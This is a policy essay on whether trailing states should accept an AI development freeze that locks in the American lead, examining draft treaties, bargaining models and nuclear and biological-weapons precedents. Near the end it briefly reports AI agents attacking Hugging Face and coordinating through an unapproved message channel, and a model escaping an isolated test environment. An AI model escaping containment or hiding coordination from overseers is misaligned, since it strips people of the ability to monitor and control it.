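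The columnist thinks Amodei assumes the last of these outcomes in his essay. In the model, the trailing player stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it receives fewer chips. Claims that the winner takes everything make an agreement harder because they make winning seem more valuable. The model simplifies the race, and chip controls might still slow a real one, but the result supports putting more effort into convincing Beijing of the danger.

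A larger American lead could also make China more dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to building human-level AI, they might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American development before the advantage became lasting. This is the same danger as in Fearon's model of preventive war.

### States behind both

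The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that American and Chinese companies are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI. For most governments, a seven-month gap between the two countries matters less than whether they can use either country's systems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A government that accepted access to American models as compensation for a freeze would have to consider that the US could order another suspension.

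China presents itself as the more generous leader. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. Xi has warned that AI could bring new historical injustices and has called for a governance framework among Global South countries. China's open-weight models make this claim more concrete, since no supplier can take back a model that a user has already downloaded. In April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service offering access to many companies' models, were Chinese. But a country that depends on downloaded models still needs China to keep releasing better ones, which gives China influence.

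Official plans elsewhere call for more AI capacity:

- The African Union's continental AI strategy of 2024 treats AI mainly as a tool for development, and calls for investment in infrastructure, data and skills.
- India made wider access to computing power one of the themes of the AI summit that it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.
- The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025 aims to build up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

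A freeze on each country's total computing power would block these plans. A limit on only the largest training runs would affect few of these governments at first, but it would keep them from ever matching the leaders' existing models.

### The Trump–Xi meetings

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House described their relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their militaries in a crisis, but none of these steps limited what either country could build.

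After the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Sharing the technology is one of the most obvious ways to compensate a trailing state, but he opposed that too, explaining that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders there that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

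Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi's more general call for human control.

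This rule would apply equally to both countries and restrict how they use AI rather than how capable it becomes. It should therefore be easier to accept than a limit on training, but it would leave the American lead in place. The United States had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance, and Bessent said the country would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

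In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel and proposed American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China.

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a research group, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, he thought an agreement with China was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United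 States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's plan reverses the order Baruch proposed in 1946, because the leading state would take the first risk. The concession would be limited, since the United States could resume before it lost its lead. But that lead is about seven months, so if China did not slow down too, negotiators would have at most that long to reach an agreement.

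## What draft AI treaties would freeze and what they offer states that are behind

Researchers have drafted rules for an AI freeze in far more detail than the politicians and executives who argued about one in 2026. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at everything, potentially for decades. The draft's limits on training would apply equally to every party, but parties that are ahead would keep what they had already built, and the United States and China would run the agreement.

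### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft counts training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. The authors describe its figures as their best guesses.

| What a developer wants to do | Rule |
|---|---|
| Train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Train a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Train a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
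| Train an existing model further | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Run a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters.

The chip rule makes the training limit hard to break in secret. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit on training a new model. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume 50 per cent use and a less precise form of arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. Even at the slower speed, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on retraining an existing model in six months.

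A compute limit alone would not stop AI from improving, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, on training across scattered chips, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue. The agreement's technical body could also approve larger training runs for purposes it considered safe.

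The training limit is low enough to affect countries far behind the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. By the paper's estimates, 1,000 H100s could reach the limit in 12 days and would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price. Many governments without a frontier developer could afford that, so by accepting the limit they would give up training runs within their reach, as well as a distant hope of matching the United States.

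### Who would keep the existing models

Existing models could stay in use, however far they exceeded the proposed compute limit. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded it. This exemption is a form of grandfathering, because a country that had not yet trained a model above the limit could no longer do so.

Suppose an American company keeps a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP while a newcomer has to stop at 10²⁴. The newcomer could match the old model only with methods 100 times as efficient. Developing them would take a little over four years at the past rate of progress, but the draft restricts the research that produces it. If the restrictions worked, the company's advantage could last as long as the halt.

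Scher and colleagues explain that many existing models are open-weight, so governments could not stop people from using them. This is a good reason to exempt open models, but not closed ones, which their owners could switch off. Closed models also provide useful services, and Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously seem likely to advance superintelligence much. That assumption is weaker now that Amodei has warned of AI increasingly helping to build its successors. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement made after AI reaches that point would also have to control the use of existing models, so leaders would have to give up more.

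The exemption would help trailing states only where the models are open. Under Article XIII, parties would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. A government could keep running a Chinese model it had downloaded, but an American company could refuse to provide its closed model.

The draft also sets no cut-off date before the agreement takes effect, so developers would have a reason to finish their largest training runs during negotiations.

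### Whether the United States would give up its lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan. They are right about future models, because the United States could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train bigger models than anyone else, and China would have a veto over changes to the limits.

But the United States would keep its existing closed models and most of the chips that run them. It could also break the limit much faster than a trailing state if the agreement collapsed. The paper's estimates show how much the number of chips matters.

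| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

If the chips were destroyed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That option was considered but rejected because monitored chips could do useful work. The choice is reasonable, but destroying the chips would have removed much more of the American lead. On balance, the draft would stop that lead from growing while leaving most of its present basis intact.

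The draft's effect on China would depend largely on chips. The draft presumes approval of AI chip sales between parties, whereas Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. But the draft does not oblige the American government to permit such sales. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both China and the United States, so the United States could stop China from buying better machines. The research rules could also stop Chinese engineers from developing their own. China is further behind in chips than in models, so these limits on chipmaking equipment may be the draft's most serious lock-in of a lead.

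### A council of two

The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, and they could admit others. A second version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give other states much more power. The table compares the two, with this version in the second column.

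| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Policy and budget | Both council members must agree | A conference in which each party has one vote |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | An international agency decides, and 30 days' silence normally counts as approval |
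| Surprise inspections of suspected sites | Both council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Amendments | Both council members must agree | No party may object |
| Funding | Council members pay | All parties pay, on a scale based on the UN's |

Under the version with two council members, either member could block a surprise inspection of its own sites, but no other state could. To train a medium-sized model for its own languages, India would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. It would also have to submit its training code to the technical body, which would pass everything it received to both governments. In the other version, the agency would keep such information confidential unless it found a violation.

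Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects who leads in AI and because they want a body that can act quickly. The second reason is somewhat persuasive, since technical limits might have to change within days. But the need for speed does not justify letting two states amend the main articles for everyone, including parties that object but would still be bound.

The second version is evidence that a more equal arrangement is at least conceivable, which matters under Buchanan and Keohane's test of feasible alternatives. But its authors admit that they are not well versed in international law, and the United States and China might refuse to let 13 other states vote on inspections of their data centres.

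### Lifting the halt, leaving and staying out

The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- years of success in solving problems of AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend;
- a consensus that the methods would also work on superintelligence;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
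- a single development project under global monitoring.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power first. Since the council would control changes to the agreement, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place on its own, and together they could end it without anyone else's consent. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but the council would not have to follow their recommendations.

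A party could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The paper reports finding no close precedent for this requirement. The requirement addresses the fear that a country might join, collect chips and then leave, but it also deprives a trailing state of most of the leverage that a right to leave normally gives. The duty formally applies to leaders too, but forcing the United States to surrender its data centres would be far harder than forcing a small state to surrender one cluster.

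States that stayed out would also face trade restrictions. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and would need authorisation to sell them most other modern chips, including those in phones and laptops. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of outsiders' AI services and limiting their supply of raw materials. A small state might sign mainly to keep buying ordinary electronics, so its signature would be weak evidence that it accepted the terms.

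Article XII goes further and permits cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes, as a last resort, against any state developing superintelligence. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to develop it. A non-member that repeated DeepSeek's 2024 training run could therefore become a target. A government that signed under such a threat might later invoke Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, as Iran could, although the parties would claim to be acting in self-defence.

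### Finke's five-year limit

Finke considers a narrower agreement between NATO members and China that would cap training compute but not research, and asks how it should end. His main test is whether an exit condition shows that the danger has passed. He also asks whether the parties can verify the condition, whether it respects their sovereignty, and whether earlier treaties have used something similar.

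A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it may arrive before AI has become any safer. Companies would also know when to lobby for the limits to end. Progress in safety research would be a better sign that the limits can be lifted, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough. A period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, though somebody who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

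Finke therefore proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He borrows the idea from the ozone convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the problem before accepting specific limits. His plan would instead set the limits first and have the parties settle later how to lift them.

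This would give China more leverage than a permanent halt would, because the United States would need China's agreement in the fifth year to extend the cap or set conditions for relaxing it. However, Finke also suggests that if unanimity looks unlikely, the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough. A trailing state outside that group would lose its leverage.

Because research could continue, the cap would also restrict capabilities less each year. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap after five years would match one that used 243 times as much compute with the original methods. A newcomer could then match a model that had originally taken 100 times its permitted compute. The leader could use better methods too, so the newcomer would not necessarily catch up, and the gap between them would depend on how freely those methods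 spread.

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison. He imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. He matches the notice period to the fastest construction time so far so that the signatories have enough time to stay ahead. An outsider that catches up would therefore count as an emergency. His recommendation offers such a state no compensation, though he expects the signatories to press it to join.

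### Rules for American companies

The proposals in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would start with American law and could later become international. The group sets out four options:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers.
2. They use at least 70 per cent of it to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish.
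3. They use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. They keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling, which outside assessors would estimate.

The second option would leave about 5 per cent of computing power for making models more capable. If a country with 100 units of computing power and another with 20 both adopted the rule, they would have 5 and 1 left for this work, so the leader would keep its five-to-one advantage. The MIRI draft would instead set the same limit on each training run for both countries.

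The third option could reduce the American lead if China did not do the same. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months. If American developers had to use nine-month-old models for research, Chinese developers could use models that were one to five months more advanced, though they would still have fewer chips.

The fourth option shows most clearly how one country's lead can affect people elsewhere. The group supposes, for illustration, that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the United States could reduce this to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. Countries with no frontier developer would face the same risk without choosing the assessors or sharing in the lead. The group would tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules.

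States that are behind might still benefit immediately. Companies that had to devote more of their computing power to serving customers might lower their prices, and anyone could read the published safety research. But the American government could bar foreign customers, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

In an international agreement, the group would go further and have all AI research published. This would make cheating easier to detect and remove much of the leader's advantage in methods. The MIRI draft would instead ban the publication of prohibited research. Which approach is safer depends on how much computing power dangerous AI requires. Publication is fairly safe if dangerous AI needs huge data centres that inspectors can find, but it could spread the danger to many more countries if better methods would let a small hidden cluster produce such AI.

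### What a state without a frontier developer would receive

Every state would benefit if an agreement prevented a catastrophe. The table lists what else each proposal would provide.

| Proposal | What the state would receive | When | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Permission to own monitored chips and run existing models | On joining | The United States or China, and the owners of closed models |
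| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The same, plus a vote and possible voluntary aid | On joining; no date for aid | The council, model owners and donors |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Use of members' computing clusters, and technical and financial help for poorer states | No date | The countries that own the clusters or pay for the help |
| Finke | A say in relaxing the limits, if it signs | Within five years | Other signatories, by refusing to agree |
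| AI Futures Project's domestic plan | More capacity for paying customers, and published safety research | Once the rules apply | American companies or the government |

The MIRI Technical Governance Team makes the most generous offer, but the draft treaty doesn't require anyone to honour it, nor does it require leading states to supply other parties with models, chips or money. Permission to buy chips is worth little to a government that can't afford them or the electricity to run them.

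Benefit sharing could mean access to models, computing power or income. Access to existing models is the quickest and probably the cheapest to provide, since the models are already running. It is also the easiest to withdraw, unless the models are open, and even then a government needs chips to run them.

Computing power would leave a state less dependent if the chips were on its own territory. Giving 1,000 H100s to each of 100 countries would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price, excluding buildings and power. That is less than the ozone treaty's fund has paid out since 1991. But AI chips typically last only a few years, and the MIRI draft has no end date, so the leaders would have to replace the chips repeatedly. They could also take back part of the benefit, because the draft allows for devices that would let the council switch the chips off remotely.

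A share of the income from AI would be more flexible, since a government could spend it on whatever its people needed most. Neither treaty draft provides for this, nor does Finke's recommendation. Money would not replace the military or industrial advantages of having advanced AI, and donors could stop paying.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their agreement, in which states would pool resources before accepting limits on training. Countries without their own AI programmes could then receive some benefits before giving anything up, which would reduce the commitment problem for trailing states. However, they present this route as hypothetical, and the treaty itself would not make a party's duties depend on whether the benefits continued.

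## Whether a shared danger justifies an unequal freeze

The draft AI treaties offer a trailing state little besides protection from a catastrophe. If the danger is great enough, that protection might be worth more than anything the state gives up. The argument for accepting an unequal freeze on this ground has four steps:

1. Continued development of frontier AI endangers everyone, including people in states that have no part in it.
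2. A freeze would lower that danger for everyone.
3. Stopping at present levels is the quickest agreement available.
4. Trailing states therefore have good reason to accept such a freeze, even though it locks in the leader's advantage.

The first step rests on evidence about AI. The second rests only partly on that evidence, because it also depends on whether the parties will keep the freeze. The third is a claim about bargaining that the record supports only weakly. The naval powers agreed in less than three months in 1921 and 1922, but the United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to settle the missile freeze of 1972, mainly because they disagreed about what to count. The fourth step depends on how much a state would lose by staying behind.

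### When a trailing state gains by joining

A simple model shows how these steps fit together. Let p_r be the chance of catastrophe if states keep racing and p_f the chance under a freeze. V_r and V_f are what survival is worth to the trailing state in each case, T is the compensation it receives, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. The state does at least as well by joining if

(1 − p_f)(V_f + T) ≥ (1 − p_r)V_r

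Suppose a lagging state values survival at 100 without a freeze but at 80 with one, because the freeze would keep it behind. Suppose also that the freeze would reduce the danger to 2 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe without a freeze | Compensation needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 15% | 7 |
| 20% | 2 |
| Above 21.6% | None |

In the first row the freeze doesn't reduce the danger at all, so the state needs full compensation for what it gives up. The threshold in the last row depends heavily on how much the state loses by staying behind. If survival under the freeze were worth 95, the state would need no compensation once the danger passed about 7 per cent. If it were worth only 50, the threshold would be 51 per cent.

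Estimates by American researchers and executives fall on both sides of 21.6 per cent. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Watson's *Warum die Angst vor der Superintelligenz wächst* reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at 10 per cent, and that Amodei has put the chance of something very bad at 25 per cent. The state in the example would need compensation of 12 at Hubinger's figure and none at Amodei's. But Hubinger and Amodei were describing different events, and both presumably allowed for the precautions they expect people to take.

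Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a figure closer to the one the model requires. In the November 2026 lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50%. He expects policy to reduce the risk, but not to a comfortable level.

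The model leaves out several things that matter to a real government:

- **Staying out.** The model compares a freeze with a race, but a small state may expect the others to freeze without it. If the danger would then be 3 per cent, staying out is worth 97 and joining without compensation only 78.4, so it would take about 19 to bring the state in. Its membership would also matter less to everyone else's safety.
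- **Broken promises.** If the state sees only an even chance that the compensation will arrive, a promise worth 12 has to become a promise worth about 24.
- **Time.** Both the danger of racing and the cost of staying behind change from year to year, and a freeze that is worth joining for two years may not be worth joining for twenty.
- **Partial disasters.** A state may care about harms far short of catastrophe, such as a rival using AI to attack its power grid, which a freeze at present levels might not prevent.

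### Whose estimate of the danger

Each state would judge the deal by its own estimate of the danger, so only governments that believe in the danger would find the argument persuasive. Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger in writing since 2024. The first version of the country's AI safety framework, released that year, described a future loss of control, according to HotNews.ro's *China a făcut deja pregătiri inițiale pentru scenariul scăpării AI*. The 2025 version, as translated in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), warned of sudden leaps in intelligence and of AI that might copy itself and compete "with humanity for control".

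On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

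An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website also accepted the danger, but argued that the right response was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI. Written in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, it cited Hinton's estimate and blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market. Another July commentary on the same site used the danger to argue for sharing technology, saying that technical barriers widen gaps between countries and increase risk.

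Chinese officials also worry about other dangers. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. He named American models, among them Anthropic's Mythos, as a possible danger to Chinese infrastructure. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

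A freeze is worth less to a government that mainly fears the models its rival already has, because stopping at present levels leaves that danger in place. If the government puts the danger at 20 per cent without a freeze and at 10 per cent with one, rather than 2 per cent, it would need compensation of about 9 instead of 2. China and the United States could therefore agree on how dangerous the race is and still disagree about how much a freeze would help.

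Chinese researchers are divided. Some engineers at leading laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because they were still behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told *People's Daily* (2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush into a disaster from which humanity could not recover. The state-owned China Daily republished the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

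Chinese and Western scientists have found it easier to agree on near-term dangers. In April 2026 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin met colleagues in London and signed a statement on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited skills might have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). In an essay from CISS, another Tsinghua institute, the writer complains that such declarations have not stopped the competition, which resumes as soon as the conference ends. The writer suspects the trouble lies in how people define AI risk.

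Opinion in other countries is also mixed. A South African commentator in the Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) wanted regulators to have the power to act before greater autonomy becomes irreversible. Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, from Singapore, found too little evidence to predict human extinction but could not rule out the risk. According to Radio 1, the Russian academic Alexander Kugaevskikh told the broadcaster RT that the fears had little basis and that calls for a pause might be attempts to limit competition. These are individuals' views and are weak evidence of what their governments would sign.

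The American government is not making the shared-danger argument either. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, although Interfax-Ukraine reported that he conceded in Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements". The United States can hardly expect China to accept a permanent disadvantage because of a danger that its own president doubts.

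### Why a deal that benefits a state may still be unfair

The joining condition gives the least that a trailing state would accept, which may be much less than its fair share. Adding a leader to the example shows the difference. Survival is worth 120 to the leader if it keeps racing and 110 under a freeze at present levels. Under a common ceiling, the leader cuts back and the trailing state may grow until they are equal. Survival is then worth 95 to each. The danger is 30 per cent without an agreement and 2 per cent under either agreement.

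| Agreement | Leader's gain | Trailing state's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 23.8 | 8.4 | 32.2 |
| Common ceiling | 9.1 | 23.1 | 32.2 |

Both agreements benefit both states and produce the same total gain. The danger gives the states a reason to prefer either agreement to the race, but no reason to prefer the freeze at present levels to the other agreement.

A greater danger also gives the trailing state reason to accept worse terms. If the danger without a freeze were 50 per cent, the state would be better off joining even if survival under the freeze were worth only 52 to it. As with the weak states that Buchanan and Keohane describe, its signature would then be little evidence of whether the shares are fair.

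### Nye's defence of nuclear inequality

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had worked on nonproliferation policy in Jimmy Carter's State Department, made the best-known argument that a shared danger can justify an unequal arrangement. In the article *NPT: The Logic of Inequality* (*Foreign Policy*, 1985) and the book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), he accepted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal but held that it was still defensible. He argued that complete disarmament was out of reach, and that nuclear war would become more likely if more states acquired the bomb for the sake of equality. The new nuclear states would share that danger, so a state without the bomb could reasonably prefer the inequality.

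Nye did not think that the danger excused whatever the nuclear states chose to do. In outline, he attached four conditions:

- they keep the weapons only for defence;
- they do not use them to take away other states' independence;
- they take special care to reduce the risk of nuclear war;
- they work to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

Nye's reasoning resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are just only if they benefit those who have least. His conditions matter for the same reason, since an arsenal no longer benefits weaker states if its owner uses it to threaten them.

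Kenneth Waltz, another American political scientist, had disputed the factual premise in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), arguing that a gradual spread might make states more cautious because none of them would risk a nuclear war. If he was right, the case for keeping the number of nuclear states low is much weaker. Most governments have sided with Nye, but his conclusion depends heavily on a forecast.

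Nye also knew that compensation could serve the leader. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye* (1987), he said the United States had hoped that exporting civil nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme would give it some leverage over the recipients. A trailing state should therefore value such compensation below its market price.

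Nye's conditions are harder to meet with frontier AI than with nuclear weapons. An AI model that a government keeps for defence can also earn money, speed up research and collect intelligence, whereas a missile can be kept solely to deter an attack. American leaders have described AI as a race to win, and Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. A freeze on those terms would fail Nye's fourth condition unless the leader also agreed to reduce its advantage later.

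### Who measures the danger and who caused it

American developers see the most capable models first, decide what to publish about them, and would profit from a freeze that kept competitors behind, so a trailing state has reason to discount their warnings. The warnings may still be true, and outsiders can check some of them. Investigators from the research non-profits METR and Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face and found that OpenAI's agents had cooperated through an unapproved message channel. In February 2026, before that attack, the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that existing AI lacked the full set of abilities needed for a complete loss of control, as Zaobao notes. A leading state that wants others to accept a higher estimate of the risk should let their experts examine the evidence.

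The leader's responsibility for the danger raises a different problem. Suppose that a trailing state faces a 30 per cent danger without a freeze, and that 25 percentage points of it come from the leader's own development. The joining condition implies that the trailing state should accept the freeze without compensation, but the leader would then benefit from having created the danger. If the comparison counted only the 5 per cent that would remain without the leader's programme, the trailing state would be owed compensation of 17.

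There is a case for counting this way, because it follows the same principle as leaving a leader's threats out of the no-deal baseline. Rich countries accepted something similar when they paid for poorer ones to give up CFCs. Zeng told *People's Daily* that technologically advanced countries have a greater responsibility to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence.

However, trailing states also create some of the danger. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August, according to HotNews.ro. Developers in trailing states also add to the pressure on the leader to hurry. Who caused the danger affects who should pay to reduce it, but it gives nobody a reason to let it continue.

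A third objection is that a freeze adopted in an emergency may never end. The leader has less reason than others to declare the emergency over, because it loses less while the freeze lasts. The trailing state's reasons for accepting the freeze can also disappear. The state in the example needs no compensation when the danger of resuming development is 25 per cent, but it would need compensation of 12 if safety research then reduced that danger to 10 per cent.

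An emergency pause can lead to a more permanent and more equal arrangement. In 1974, biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. The next year, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California discussed precautions matched to the risk of each experiment, and guidelines followed. But this case differs from a freeze between rival countries, because several of the scientists who called for the halt were leaders in the field who stopped their own experiments, and they had no reason to keep a rival country behind.

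### An equal ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can answer a shared danger with the same prohibition for everyone. It opened for signature in April 1972, four years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came into force in 1975, and has more than 180 parties. Article I bans them from developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The convention makes no exception for states that already had such weapons, and Article II gave every party nine months to destroy its stocks or convert them to peaceful use. Article X commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes.

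The leading states could accept an equal ban on biological weapons because they gave up little. President Nixon had already renounced the weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for deterrence, since the United States had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to make, so the United States was better off if nobody had them than if anyone could. The ban left in place the much more important inequality in nuclear weapons.

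The convention also has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States kept its nuclear deterrent throughout, which limited what the Soviet Union could gain by cheating. A state that gave up its most capable AI while a rival secretly kept its own might have no comparable protection.

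Frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because the leader values it highly. But an equal ban is easier for a technology that nobody has yet. If no state has built superintelligence, a ban on building it takes only a future advantage from the leader. The trailing states would then object to the limits on less capable AI.

### When a common ceiling is possible

Whether safety requires unequal limits depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the leader's best models are at 100 on some scale of capability and a trailing state's are at 60. If models become dangerous only above 120, a ceiling of 100 for both is about as safe as freezing them at 100 and 60. If models become dangerous above 80, the freeze leaves the leader's models in the dangerous range, and the leader has to cut back. In either case, the danger is no reason to hold the trailing state at 60.

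The safety argument for unequal limits is stronger if the danger grows with the number of developers. Each additional laboratory with a capable model is another place where somebody might steal the model or a test might go wrong. Nye made this argument about nuclear weapons, and it also applies to the cyberattacks and biological misuse that the scientists in London warned about. The argument is weaker where the trailing state's models are open-weight. It also supports having few developers rather than any particular one, so a jointly run laboratory would satisfy it too.

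A common ceiling must also be acceptable to the leader. The next table applies the joining condition to both states in the earlier example, assuming they agree on the danger.

| Chance of catastrophe without an agreement | Freeze at present levels | Common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both refuse | Leader refuses |
| 18% | Leader accepts; trailing state needs about 4 | Leader refuses |
| 25% | Both accept | Both accept |

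When the danger is 18 per cent, the leader gains enough from the freeze to compensate the trailing state adequately, so an unequal freeze with compensation may be the best agreement available. At 25 per cent, both states would also accept a common ceiling. The leader begins to prefer that ceiling to the race at about 22 per cent, almost the same point at which the trailing state would accept an unequal freeze without compensation. Different values would move these thresholds, but a greater danger always makes the leader more willing to accept equality, so a leader that describes the danger as overwhelming and still refuses a common ceiling is bargaining for a larger share.

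A common ceiling is harder to verify than a freeze, because inspectors can treat any new construction as a violation of a freeze but have to measure how far a trailing state has grown under a ceiling. A common ceiling might also leave more danger than a freeze, because it allows more developers to reach the frontier. But in the example, even if the remaining danger under the ceiling were 5 per cent instead of 2, both states would still prefer it to a race with a 25 per cent danger.

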